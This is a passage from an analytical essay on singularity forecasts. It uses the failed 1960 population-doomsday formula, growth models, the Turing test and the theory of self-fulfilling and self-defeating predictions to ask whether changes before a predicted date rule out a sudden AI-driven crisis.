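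Some of the fall may have been a response to warnings, since alarm about population certainly influenced policy. Newkey-Burden (2026), in *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday*, reports that people used the 1960 paper in lobbying and in court. Governments and donors paid for family planning on a large scale, and India's government sterilised millions of people in the mid-1970s, many of them under pressure.

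China, with more than a fifth of the world's people, went furthest in lowering its birth rate. Chinese women had about six children each in 1970 and fewer than three by 1979. The one-child policy cannot explain that drop because it began only around 1980. But the government had been campaigning forcefully for later marriage and fewer births since the early 1970s, so the drop may not have been spontaneous.

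But given the timing, warnings cannot have been the main cause everywhere. The world's population growth rate peaked three years after the paper appeared, and French families had been getting smaller since the eighteenth century. Brazil's fertility fell from about six children per woman in 1960 to little more than two in 2000 without a national programme to limit births. The economist Lant Pritchett argued in 1994 that the number of children women said they wanted accounted for about 90% of the differences in fertility between countries. If he is right, programmes that only supply contraception play a modest role, though a campaign can also change how many children people want.

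In an experiment that began in 1977 in Matlab, a rural district of Bangladesh, health workers brought contraceptives and maternal care door to door in about half of 141 villages. Fertility fell in both groups of villages, but it fell further in the villages they visited, to about 15% below the level in the others.

No one knows exactly how much of the worldwide decline the warnings caused. Most likely, they and the programmes they inspired made it happen sooner, especially in Asia, but most of it would have happened anyway. Parents who expect their children to survive need fewer births to have the family they want. Schooling makes children more expensive and gives women other uses for their time, and children in cities don't help on a farm. The forecast was therefore partly self-defeating, but the larger cause of the decline was prosperity, which was supposed to keep raising *a* but eventually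 lowered it.

### What a resistive term can and cannot do

Benford remarked in 1998 that a resistive term removes any singularity, and this history fits his remark well. By resistance he meant glitches, failures of power and support, and conflict with the people left behind. Vinge had wondered what form such a term would take. In the population case, the resistance came mainly from couples' decisions about their families, while many experts were watching the food supply.

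The mathematics is short. With k = 1, the population equation is dN/dt = aN². If N starts at N₀, the solution is

N = N₀ / (1 − aN₀t),

which reaches infinity when t = 1/(aN₀). Now subtract a term that is negligible while N is small but grows faster than N²:

dN/dt = aN² − bN³ = aN²(1 − N/M), where M = a/b.

When the population N reaches M, the two terms cancel and growth stops. Any positive b, however small, removes the infinity. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* uses a more general brake, 1 − (N/M)^μ, and finds that several settings fit the population record, so past data show that some brake exists but don't determine which one.

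The Russian physicist Sergei Kapitza removed the infinity differently. On the simple hyperbola, the number of people added each year is C/(t₁ − t)², which becomes infinite at t₁. Kapitza (2006), in *Global Population Blow-up and After*, adds a constant to the denominator:

dN/dt = C / ((t₁ − t)² + τ²).

Far from t₁ the constant hardly matters. Close to t₁ it stops the denominator from reaching zero, so yearly growth peaks at C/τ² and then declines. The total follows

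N = (C/τ) arccot((t₁ − t)/τ),

and levels off at πC/τ. Kapitza set C at 1.63 × 10^11, t₁ at 1995 and τ at 45 years, roughly the scale of a human generation or working life. These values give 6.1 billion people for 2000, 7.8 billion for 2025 and a ceiling of 11.4 billion. The middle figure is about 5% too low, a good result beside the 96 billion of the original formula.

Yakovenko applies a similar correction to N itself, which removes the infinity and produces a peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, followed by a decline. The UN's count had already reached 8.23 billion in 2025 and is still rising, so he seems to have put the peak too early and too low, even allowing for the World Bank figures he uses, which run slightly below the UN's.

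Some resistive term was certain in 1960, but Benford's remark is no help in judging whether it would take effect soon enough to prevent a catastrophe. Demographers objected at the time, as Newkey-Burden recounts, that about a quarter of all people are women of childbearing age and that a pregnancy takes nine months. Even if every one of these women had a baby each year, population could grow by no more than about 25% a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from late 2022, by which time it already gives a population of about 46 billion. If biology had been the only limit, the world would have avoided the singularity but still suffered a catastrophe.

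A weaker resistive term also makes the final climb faster. The hyperbolic quantity in the first table starts at 1 and reaches infinity in year 20. With a small resistive term added, it climbs to a ceiling instead, still around year 20.

| Ceiling (a/b) | Time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 10 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2 hours 20 minutes |

All three curves are finite and smooth, but that would not reassure anyone living through the last one. The climb takes about 13.3/(aM), so making b a hundred times smaller makes it a hundred times faster.

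Population growth slowed gradually because the resistance to it was strong. The UN's projected peak is only about three and a half times the 1960 population. With a ceiling of 10.3 billion and the 1960 growth constant, the equation gives a rise from 10% to 90% of the ceiling in about 230 years. The actual rise, from one billion in the early nineteenth century to the 9.3 billion the UN projects for the early 2040s, should take about as long. Whether a resistive term prevents a crisis depends on its size, which the remark that one always exists does not specify. Vinge also expected superhuman machines to build their own infrastructure soon, which would free them from much of the human resistance Benford had in mind.

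### The same loop in economic output

Economic output seems to have followed a hyperbola too, which makes the failure of the population hyperbola more relevant to technology. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) fits estimates of world output from AD 1 to 1973 with a quadratic hyperbola, in which output is proportional to 1/(t₀ − t)². This could happen if output per person rose in proportion to population, so that total output rose with the square of population. A simple hyperbola fits almost as well, which suggests that the data provide little evidence about the exact mechanism.

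The economist Michael Kremer had supplied a mechanism in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), with inventors in place of von Foerster's coalitions. Each person has some small chance of having a useful idea, and everyone can then use it, so technology improves at a percentage rate proportional to the number of people. Better technology yields more food, and in a poor society the population then grows until income per person is back at subsistence. Population therefore grows in step with technology, so its percentage growth rate is also proportional to its size, which again gives dN/dt = aN².

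Kremer tested this with a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated Eurasia and Africa from the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If more people produce more ideas, the larger regions should have advanced further. By about 1500, the regions ranked in the same order by technology and population density as by size, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. The pattern is striking, but five regions are too few to rule out other explanations, such as differences in which plants and animals people could domesticate.

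Population then stopped rising with the food supply. In *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled* (2019), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a loop in which more people have more ideas, ideas produce more wealth, and wealth supports more people. Once richer people began having fewer children, more wealth no longer led to more people, and the loop lost its source of new researchers. World output grew by almost 5% a year between 1950 and 1973, and by about 3% a year over the following decades. Alexander calls his argument very speculative (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2019) and credits most of its good ideas to Christiano, who had made a related point in reply to Felten.

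David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a statistical model of world output since 10,000 BC in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). In his model, growth depends on the size of the economy and is subject to random shocks, so that one good or bad century does not decide the result. The model's projected output reaches infinity in a median year of 2047. Roodman read this as a sign that the world economy is less stable than a century of steady growth suggests, not as a literal forecast, and he noted that recent growth had fallen short of the model's predictions. Alexander's broken loop would produce such a shortfall.

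Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, doubts that the early figures can support this argument. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), he argues that estimates for most of the period before 1500 are close to guesswork, and that a single jump in the growth rate around the Industrial Revolution can explain the acceleration about as well as a law that held for ten thousand years. Under a continuous law, growth speeds up whenever the economy gets larger. But if one unusual event raised the growth rate, the next rise may need another such event, and its date cannot be predicted from the old curve.

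Yakovenko's results partly support both sides. He finds a sharp change of regime around 1700, as Garfinkel would expect, but also faster-than-exponential growth for more than four thousand years before it. The second finding depends on the estimates that Garfinkel distrusts.

### Whether machines could mend the loop

Supporters of the thesis have a good reply to the population case. The loop broke because wealth no longer produced more people, but if machines could do the work of people, including research, wealth could buy more machines instead. Alexander suggests that AI could revive the old acceleration this way.

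The equations allow a singularity driven by machines. If M machines produce output in proportion to AM, where A is the level of technology, and their owners spend a fixed share of output on new machines, then dM/dt is proportional to AM. If the machines also do the research and A rises in proportion to M, dM/dt is proportional to M². This is the doomsday equation with machines in place of people, so growth would no longer slow because parents chose to stop at two children. Nor would the machines be bound by the human timescale, Kapitza's τ, which was about 45 years. Yearly growth in his formula peaks at C/τ², so a τ of five years with the same C would make the peak 81 times as high.

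The reply shows that the population slowdown need not repeat itself, but the new loop would close only if machines replaced people at every step and A kept rising in proportion to M as ideas became harder to find. Zaccone and colleagues study one physical version of the loop, in which humanoid robots build more humanoid robots. They find that growth sustains itself only if each robot adds more than one new robot to the stock over its working life. Below that threshold, robots can still become very numerous, but only as fast as people choose to build factories for them. The dates at which robots might outnumber people vary widely with the assumptions, much more than the threshold does.

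## Four ways a predicted event can change before it arrives

The population forecast of 1960 failed mainly because birth rates fell, and to a lesser extent because people acted on the warnings. These are separate reasons, but people who expect no singularity often treat them and two others as a single reason. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did so recently when he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work, would come and "go whooshing by". According to Windows Central's *Altman predicts AGI will reshape society before we're ready*, he added that it "won't actually be the singularity", because societies adapt better than anyone thinks.

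Suppose engineers forecast that a town's reservoir will run dry in 2040. First, the process may change because the rains return. Second, people may react to the forecast and use less water. Third, the surroundings may change. If the town gets its water from the sea by 2040, the reservoir can run dry on schedule without anyone going thirsty. Fourth, attention and definitions may change. Officials may call a reservoir "low" when it holds only wet mud, and newspapers may have moved on to other subjects, even though the taps still fail.

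### When the process changes

Chislenko used a family example to show how a projection can extend a trend after its mechanism has stopped working. He remembered working out with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if he kept doubling his height every five years. For a boy of 1.2 metres, the answer is about ten years. The calculation is silly because everyone knows that children stop growing. Chislenko thought that simply extending the population curve, or Moore's law (the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years), was no better. He wrote that a projection without an analysis of mechanisms is "just a mental exercise".

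The objector also has to analyse a mechanism. Anyone can name what will stop the boy's growth and roughly when, but saying only that every process changes eventually does not provide that kind of explanation.

The claim that old mechanisms don't last is hard to use against the singularity thesis, because the thesis also predicts that the mechanism will change. The pace of computer design depends on people as long as people do the designing, and Good and Vinge expected that to end. Chislenko himself expected a shift of this kind. He thought that once artificial systems outgrew the biological world, development would stop relying on what nature had accumulated and turn to "self-engineering", with a pattern of growth that might be quite different. A change in the process could therefore start a crisis as easily as prevent one.

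### When people react to the forecast

Cryptographers have known since the 1990s that a large enough quantum computer could break much of the encryption on the internet. NIST, the American standards agency, published replacements in 2024, before anyone had such a computer. If everyone switches in time, there will be little encryption left that it can break. The cryptographers' warning is a reflexive prediction, one whose publication affects whether it comes true.

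Reacting to a forecast can also make things worse. Vinge imagined two states with military programmes to build a superhuman intellect. Both believe the forecast and are convinced that whoever finishes first wins for good, so they hurry. They spy on each other with better and better technology, and the race speeds up until both take enormous risks in its final hours. He thought this might be "a real extinction event".

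### When the surroundings change

Sandberg gave the best example of an event that arrives late, after the world has changed. He was one of the thirteen commentators of 1998, when Moore's law implied nanoscale chip components by about 2020. He attributed the continuing trend to the industry's own expectations, the spread of computers into new uses, and software that expanded to use whatever hardware was available. Then he supposed that nanoscale components turn out to be harder to make than expected and arrive in 2030.

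Sandberg argued that the industry would keep changing during the ten-year delay, so it would be careless to predict the same event ten years later. The forces behind the trend might weaken as companies lowered their expectations and programmers learned to write more efficient software. Or they might push in a new direction, for instance towards large numbers of processors working in parallel instead of more powerful single ones. By 2030 the new components might be feasible but less important, because the industry would have moved in another direction. His example therefore includes both a change in the process (the delay) and a change in the surroundings (the components' lost importance).

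The industry did turn to parallel processors, earlier than in Sandberg's story, but the change brought machine intelligence closer instead of leading away from the predicted future as he had imagined. Ordinary processors stopped getting much faster around 2005 because faster chips ran too hot, so manufacturers put several processors on each chip instead. Graphics chips, which have thousands of small processors, suited the training of neural networks, and from about 2012 they drove the advances that led to today's AI.

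Vinge doubted that old investments would delay new technology for long. In his reply to Sandberg, he predicted an era of "throw-away" infrastructure, in which new technology would be so superior and easy to install that people would have to adopt it, however much they had spent on the old. This fits software well but not chip factories, which each cost billions of dollars and take years to build.

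The philosopher Max More, another of the commentators, applied the idea to superintelligence. He expected it to arrive among billions of people already augmented by technology, and thought that even a very advanced machine would then make no dramatic difference. More assumed, but did not show, that these people would keep up. Some events also depend very little on their surroundings. An asteroid that hits a city does much the same damage however the city's industries have changed before the impact.

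### When attention moves

Chislenko remarked that people watch whatever is about to peak, which may be why forecasters keep choosing quantities that soon fall short of the forecasts. His own favourites had changed several times in 25 years, from population through energy and space to computing. He thought that people, in their excitement, see all of history as preparation for the explosion of the latest favourite.

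Extending current growth could badly mislead a forecaster if the quantity follows a logistic curve. Such a quantity adds the most units per year when it is at half its ceiling. A forecaster who first notices it then, and assumes its current percentage growth will continue, will expect it to reach four times the ceiling after three doublings. In the time predicted for those doublings, it will reach only 98% of the ceiling.

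But the argument works only if people notice a quantity because its yearly increases are large. Forecasters who looked for the highest percentage growth instead would pick quantities that still had most of their growth ahead of them.

Chislenko's list has held up fairly well, except on computing, which matters most here. Population growth peaked in the 1960s. World energy use grew by about 5% a year in that decade and by roughly 2% a year in later ones. The last astronauts left the Moon in 1972. Chislenko expected people to lose interest in computing next, and the clock speed of a single processor did level off within about seven years. But the fastest supercomputer went from a little over a trillion operations per second in 1998 to more than a million trillion in 2024.

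Engineers also follow whatever is booming, as Vinge pointed out, and with good reason, since they use fast progress in chips to make up for slow progress in batteries. He had made an exception for computing because he thought its link to superhuman minds gave people an "external, objective excuse" for watching it closely. Chislenko's commentary had already partly answered this. He wrote that if a computer could model a small insect's intelligence in 1998, a million times more memory and speed would give only "a lot of very fast insects", unless someone also found better design methods.

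Both were partly right. AI did need better methods, but the ones that worked were methods for turning more computing power into more ability. On this question, Vinge's exception has matched events better than Chislenko's rule.

Chislenko had another reason to deny that there would be a single moment. He preferred the term "Concept Horizon" to "singularity" because a horizon implies an observer, has many possible points of entry, and never stays in one place. He thought the world had already become too complicated for most people to predict, so their singularity had already happened. If he was right, billions of people crossed the horizon without a crisis, which suggests that Vinge's readers were alarmed by something else. A horizon marks the limit of a person's understanding, but people can be harmed by things they don't understand. A worker who cannot follow monetary policy can still lose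 his job in a recession. Chislenko also granted that growth in many areas would keep outpacing ordinary people's ability to analyse it or take part, so the problem of response time remains.

### The Turing test and the moving definition of AI

A threshold can also pass with little notice because people no longer agree on what it marks. In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot reliably pick out the person.

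*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports about a thousand rounds of the game, each up to five minutes long, played by 284 people. The interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual person. They chose Meta's LLaMa-3.1 56% of the time, which is close to chance. Both models had instructions to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang. With only a minimal prompt, their figures were 36% and 38%. The interrogators chose ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, which shows that they were not choosing at random. In a second experiment with fifteen-minute games, the figures were 59% for GPT-5, 56% for LLaMa-3.1 and 17% for ELIZA.

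Machines have therefore passed, but the test no longer measures quite what Turing had in mind. He expected questions about chess, arithmetic and poetry. In these games, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning only 12% of the time and made small talk 61% of the time, and a witness who didn't know something was more likely to be human. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect of an AI. Over sixty years, people's idea of a machine had changed far more than the program had. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test is increasingly measuring "humanlikeness".

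Few people treated the result as a turning point. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) calls it strange "how much daily life just kept going" after a milestone that people had discussed for decades. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* attributes this to people raising the standard for intelligence whenever AI meets it. Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) summarizes the article as saying that someone from 1995 might call today's systems superhuman. Altman has proposed that everyone agree AGI "kinda went whooshing by" too. Anyone can claim this because AGI has no agreed definition. Altman admitted in the same remarks that "we never defined that", according to Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AGI might have already whooshed by*.

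People were narrowing the definition of AI long before chatbots. Computer scientists have a saying that AI is whatever hasn't been done yet. Reading printed text and recognising speech counted as AI until they worked reliably, and then people saw them as ordinary software. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, critics attributed its victory to brute force.

Some of this is moving the goalposts, but some of it reflects what people learned from the earlier tests. Many had assumed that chess at that level required general intelligence, and Deep Blue showed that it didn't, because it could do nothing but play chess. A revision seems fair if the critic can say what the old test failed to measure and commits to a new test before seeing the result. By that standard, it is reasonable to ask for harder versions of Turing's game. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest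 games lasting hours, expert interrogators, and rewards for getting the answer right.

An unnoticed threshold may still have mattered. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture in geometry that Paul Erdős made eighty years earlier. The essay *But Dumbo could already fly?* reports that a mathematician then got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was already publicly available, to reproduce the result. In August another unreleased model solved ten more open problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, two models already on the market then settled one of the ten by themselves. Knowing which problem can be solved is a large hint, so this doesn't prove that somebody could easily have found the proofs sooner. But the public models had some of the ability before anyone knew of it, and the same could happen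 with an ability to do harm.

Milestones can also come too quickly for anyone to mark them properly, even when specialists notice them. That August, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wearily told readers that he knew about whatever they were writing to him about. In late November, Zvi's *AI #196* introduced the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, with the words "Oh, and also". The same newsletter shows that specialists were paying attention, quoting Aaronson's reaction to the recent run of proofs, a single expletive repeated four times.

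### From a changed event to no crisis

Put together, the four claims make an argument of this form:

1. Forecasters arrive at a sudden crisis by extending a present trend to a later date.
2. Before that date, the process, people's behaviour, the surroundings or the meaning of the event will change.
3. If any of these changes, the event that arrives will differ from the event in the forecast.
4. So the crisis will not occur as forecast.
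5. So no sudden crisis will occur.

Premise 1 fits the population forecast and Kurzweil's charts. It fits Good's argument less well, because he reasoned from what a machine designer could do rather than by extending a curve.

Premise 2 is close to certain over a century, but less so over shorter periods. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one-in-five chance in any decade that the mechanism driving a trend will stop working. In 1993, when Vinge gave 2030 as his outer date, the chance of this happening by then was 56%. With four years left, it is about 9%. An objection can therefore be strong when a forecast is made and weak by the time the date is near, although mechanisms would also be replaced sooner in a world that changes faster.

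Premise 3 is true if "differ" means differ in any respect, but then it is too weak to support the argument. By that standard, even a hurricane that comes ashore an hour late and ten miles further north differs from the one forecast.

The main problem is the step from 4 to 5, which works only if change always makes an event milder or more gradual. Population growth did become milder. Good's ultraintelligent machine, which he thought would probably exist by 2000, was merely late. Other events change for the worse. In March 2007 Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve, said that problems in the risky mortgage market seemed likely to stay contained. Within eighteen months they had helped bring down the investment bank Lehman Brothers.

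Threats can also come early and from an unexpected source. Cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers. In December 2026, before any quantum computer was large enough to be a danger, AI models found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. Zvi's *AI #197* reports that US agencies and eight technology companies urged a rapid switch to the newer standards. He warns readers to expect AI to gain abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance". Zvi shares this premise with the objector but draws the opposite conclusion from it.

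The argument counts equally against forecasts of gradual change. These also extend a trend, usually the steady economic growth of the past century, whose mechanism and surroundings will change, so if such change were enough to rule out a forecast, it would rule these out too.

Chislenko's history of attention gives people reason to distrust any exact date from forecasters who fix on the latest trend, because such forecasters have often been wrong. But four quantities are too few to show that every growth trend slows, let alone that each one slows before it does damage.

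### What would count against the objection

Someone who holds the objection loosely can make it fit any outcome, by saying that the event changed whether no crisis comes or one comes in an unexpected form. AI News' *Sam Altman OpenAI superintelligence era has begun* (2025) reports that in June 2025 Altman declared that "the takeoff has started" and that it was "much less weird" than it seemed it should be. It is hard to think of news in the following year that would have forced him to take this back.

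Vinge suggested imagining that it is 2050, that nothing he described has happened, and that you have to write an essay on why this was obvious all along. He suspected that most analysts would call it obvious. Objectors could try the reverse and write the essay for a 2050 in which a crisis did come. If they could do so without giving up any part of their position, the position made no prediction.

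Vinge also named signs that people could check. If programmers kept to deterministic engineering and their large systems kept failing, he would bet against a singularity. He would see a sign of one if the most powerful systems came to resemble animals more than machinery, if the best research groups stopped running short of scientists and engineers, or if technology caused lasting unemployment. Developers now train their most powerful systems instead of writing them line by line, and often cannot predict how those systems will behave, so the first of these signs has largely appeared. AI has started to do some of the work of scientists. The evidence on lasting unemployment is much less clear.

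The objection can become testable in the same way, if its supporters say which change they expect.

| Reason to expect no crisis | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The process will change | The trend keeps its doubling time well past the date when the objector expected it to slow |
| People will react in time | People hear the warning and do nothing, or race one another |
| The surroundings will have changed | The event comes, and institutions cope no better than they would have when forecasters first described it |
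| The event will pass unnoticed | It does pass unnoticed, and people later trace serious harm to it |

Objectors would also have to choose their measure beforehand. Chislenko expected computer speed to be one of the trends that lose their importance, but he did not say whether he meant the clock rate of one processor or the output of a whole machine. Whether growth in speed slowed depends on which measure is used.

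## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Of the four reasons to expect no crisis, only the claim that people will react in time depends on someone having made a forecast. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in *Performative Prediction*, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy are impossible, because a forecast published with enough authority changes what people do and so changes the result. If this held for all social events, a widely believed date for the singularity would be wrong because people believed it. Later work showed that Morgenstern's argument fails in many cases, but not all.

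### Prophecies that defeat or fulfil themselves

The American sociologist Robert Merton gave an early example of a self-defeating prediction in a 1936 article on the unintended consequences of deliberate action. Karl Marx had predicted that wealth would become more concentrated and the working masses more miserable. Socialists spread the prediction, workers organised partly in response, and their unions slowed the process Marx had described.

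Twelve years later, *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) described the opposite case. Merton imagined a sound bank in 1932 that is ruined when depositors hear a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. He defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. He also mentioned two nations that think war between them is inevitable and arm against each other until it comes.

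Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions both make a forecaster's record misleading. If a rumour causes a bank to fail, whoever started it can cite the failure as proof, although the bank would have survived for years without the rumour. A warning that prevents a disaster looks mistaken in the record, because the disaster never happened.

The philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father, so his parents abandon him as a baby. He grows up without knowing them, mistakes his father for a stranger, and kills him in a fight. The prophecy comes true because his parents acted on it. Other scholars have since rediscovered the idea under names such as "bootstrapped induction", according to *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009).

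### Which predictions count as reflexive

In "Reflexive Predictions" (1963), the philosopher Roger Buck tried to define these cases exactly. He discussed an economist who predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. Farmers believe the prediction and plant other crops, so the glut never comes and the price may even rise.

*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) sets out Buck's four conditions for a prediction to affect its own outcome. First, the choice to publish the prediction or keep it private must have changed whether it came true. Second, that choice must have done so by giving people beliefs that affected what they did. Third, people must have believed the prediction and acted on it, or been ready to if they had heard it. Fourth, something about the publication or its effects must have been unusual or unexpected.

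Philosophers disagreed about whether a prediction had to act through beliefs to count as changing its own outcome. In 1956 Adolf Grünbaum challenged Merton's view that predictions change events only in human affairs. He described a computer that predicts a missile will miss its target and sends the missile a correction that makes it hit. Buck answered that a missile obeys instructions and has no beliefs to act on. In 1973 George Romanos criticised Buck's definition, dropped the requirement for beliefs, and asked only whether the way a prediction was worded and published affected its truth.

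Harel shows why that is too broad. Suppose a scientist predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors cover his prediction because the topic is fashionable, and their reports bring the total up to his figure. The prediction comes true because he made it, but none of the editors needed to believe or even understand it. An objection that relies on people heeding a warning therefore depends on the narrower idea, in which people react to the content of the forecast.

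The definition also affects whether the 1960 population forecast counts as self-defeating. Harel requires that people's reaction be enough to make the prediction false. Birth rates would have fallen a long way without any warning, so it is doubtful that the reaction alone made the forecast false. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) instead defines a prediction as reflexive if publishing it makes the event more or less likely. By that standard the population forecast was self-defeating. But a reaction that makes a crisis less likely may still leave it quite likely.

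Harel wants a test that scientists can apply without guessing what would have happened otherwise. He compares the predictions a theory made before people believed it with those it made afterwards. If the earlier predictions were right and the later ones wrong, people's reaction to the theory may have caused the errors. Nobody can apply this test to the singularity, because forecasters have no earlier singularities to test their theories on.

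### A forecast that allows for the reaction

Morgenstern's argument seems to imply that a forecaster can never stop making corrections. The forecaster corrects the forecast to allow for people's reaction, people react to the corrected forecast, and it needs correcting again. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, showed how to avoid this, and Herbert Simon applied their proof to elections. They looked for a self-consistent forecast, a number that is still right after everyone has reacted to it.

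Suppose publishing a risk p leads to an actual risk R(p), and R is continuous, meaning it never jumps. Draw a square with the published risk along the bottom and the actual risk up the side. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The curve R starts at the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends at the right edge, on or below it. Because the curve is unbroken, it must meet the diagonal at some point, and any such point gives a correct public forecast.

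For example, suppose the risk of some disaster is

R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p.

Suppose the risk would be 0.8 if nobody heard a forecast. If the forecaster publishes 0.8, people take precautions and the risk falls to 0.32. If she publishes 0.5, the risk falls by 0.3 to 0.5, so her forecast is accurate even though it has cut the risk by three-eighths. People's reactions therefore don't have to falsify a forecast, and an accurate forecast can still leave considerable danger.

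In this example, repeatedly correcting the forecast would also have led to the answer. Publishing 0.8 gives 0.32, publishing 0.32 gives 0.61, and further corrections give 0.44 and 0.54, approaching 0.5. Buck thought the theorem depended on the corrections converging in this way. Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that he had misunderstood it. Suppose people react more sharply, so that the risk is 0.8 for forecasts up to 0.35, 0.1 for forecasts from 0.7 upwards, and 1.5 − 2p in between. Publishing 0.8 now gives 0.1 and publishing 0.1 gives 0.8, so the corrections alternate between the two forever. But a forecast of 0.5 is still correct, because 1.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

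To find the correct forecast, the forecaster still has to know how people will react. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how much they will believe her. If people in the first example take the forecast only half as seriously, the risk is 0.8 − 0.3p and the self-consistent forecast rises from 0.5 to about 0.62. So a correct forecast may exist without anyone ever learning what it is. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless forecasters use only a very narrow class of data.

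### When no public forecast is correct

Now suppose that nobody acts when the published risk is below 0.5, which leaves the actual risk at 0.8, and that everyone acts once the published risk reaches 0.5, which cuts the actual risk to 0.1. Any forecast below 0.5 is then too low, and any other forecast is too high. The curve of actual risk against published risk jumps over the diagonal, where the two are equal, so no single number is correct.

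Harel argues that jumps are common. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can only be a multiple of 10%, so it cannot vary continuously. Shoppers who accept a price of $39.99 may refuse to pay $40. The voting example is correct but not very damaging, since in a city of a million voters each jump is one vote, and a forecast that is wrong by one vote is good enough. A jump from 0.8 to 0.1 would be more damaging.

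Reactions to a forecast are less likely to jump sharply when many people decide separately. Some take precautions at a published risk of 0.2 and others only at 0.7, so the total reaction changes gradually. The reaction can change abruptly when a single government waits for a fixed trigger. A few companies and governments control most of the resources for building advanced AI, so their reaction to a forecast could well be abrupt.

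People may also react in ways that no forecaster can know. In another of Harel's examples, a physicist predicts that an asteroid will hit Earth in 100 days and correctly adds that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer then invents one that can. Others may try to prove the forecaster wrong, like a player in a game of matching coins who sees her opponent's coin before showing her own. Grunberg and Modigliani considered such deliberate defiance unimportant in practice. Harel disagrees, and suggests that firms under price controls may deliberately create shortages to discredit the officials who set the price.

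### Performative prediction in machine learning

Computer scientists have recently returned to the problem because their models also change what they predict. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a model that recommends the fastest road, which then becomes congested because many drivers take it. Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues founded the study of *performative prediction* in 2020 to deal with models whose predictions affect later data.

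Engineers usually handle changing data by retraining the model repeatedly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that this settles on a stable result if the reaction to the forecast is weak enough. In the example with R(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p, each change in the forecast moves the risk by only 0.6 times as much, so retraining settles. In the sharper example the factor is 2, and retraining never settles.

A prediction is *performatively stable* if it is the best one for the data that appear after its publication. It is *performatively optimal* if no other prediction would have a smaller error when each is judged on the data that would follow its own publication. In Merton's bank example, suppose depositors stay calm if the published risk of failure is below 0.4, and the bank has a 0.1 chance of failing. At 0.4 or above, enough of them withdraw their money to raise the chance to 0.5. Both 0.1 and 0.5 are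 correct if published, so both are stable. The average squared error is 0.09 for the lower forecast and 0.25 for the higher one, so only the lower one is optimal. But a forecaster who has always published 0.5 sees banks fail half the time and has no reason to change. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare such stable predictions to echo chambers.

They conclude that a forecaster can predict well either by learning how things are or by steering them towards a state that is easier to predict. Someone who gives a warning is usually steering too, but towards safety, and may not mind being wrong. In the example with no correct forecast, publishing a forecast of 0.5 is inaccurate but cuts the risk from 0.8 to 0.1.

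Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that forecasters can cope even when a tiny change in the forecast makes the risk jump, if they sometimes choose between forecasts at random. Suppose the risk of disaster is 0.1 when a forecaster publishes 0.5, and 0.8 when she publishes slightly less. Over many similar cases, she picks between the two at random, publishing 0.5 three times in seven and the lower number the other four times. Disasters then happen (3 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.8)/7 of the time, which is exactly half, so her forecasts are right on average. They are also useless, because she announces about 0.5 whether the real risk is 0.1 or 0.8. Perdomo proves that forecasts can pass very demanding tests of this kind and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

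His method also needs many rounds of prediction and outcome, and its error halves only when the number of rounds quadruples. A hospital predicting heart disease can meet that requirement, but a singularity would happen once. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) proposes rating a predictive model by how strongly it changes its surroundings and how severe the changes are. A forecast of the singularity could have severe effects, but nobody has measured how strongly it changes its surroundings.

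### When a warning defeats itself

Under the theory, a warning can prevent a disaster, make it less likely, or cause it. It can prevent the disaster only if people believe it and those who do have the ability, incentive and time to act. The responses to Ebola, the year 2000 computer problem and AI test these conditions in practice.

It is harder to convince people that a singularity is coming than that wheat will run short. Farmers have seen shortages before, but nobody has seen an intelligence explosion, and several predicted dates for one have already passed. Each failed date gives people a reason to ignore the next forecast, even if it is a better one. Public worry also changes little if the directors of the leading laboratories don't believe the forecast, or if they believe it and see an opportunity.

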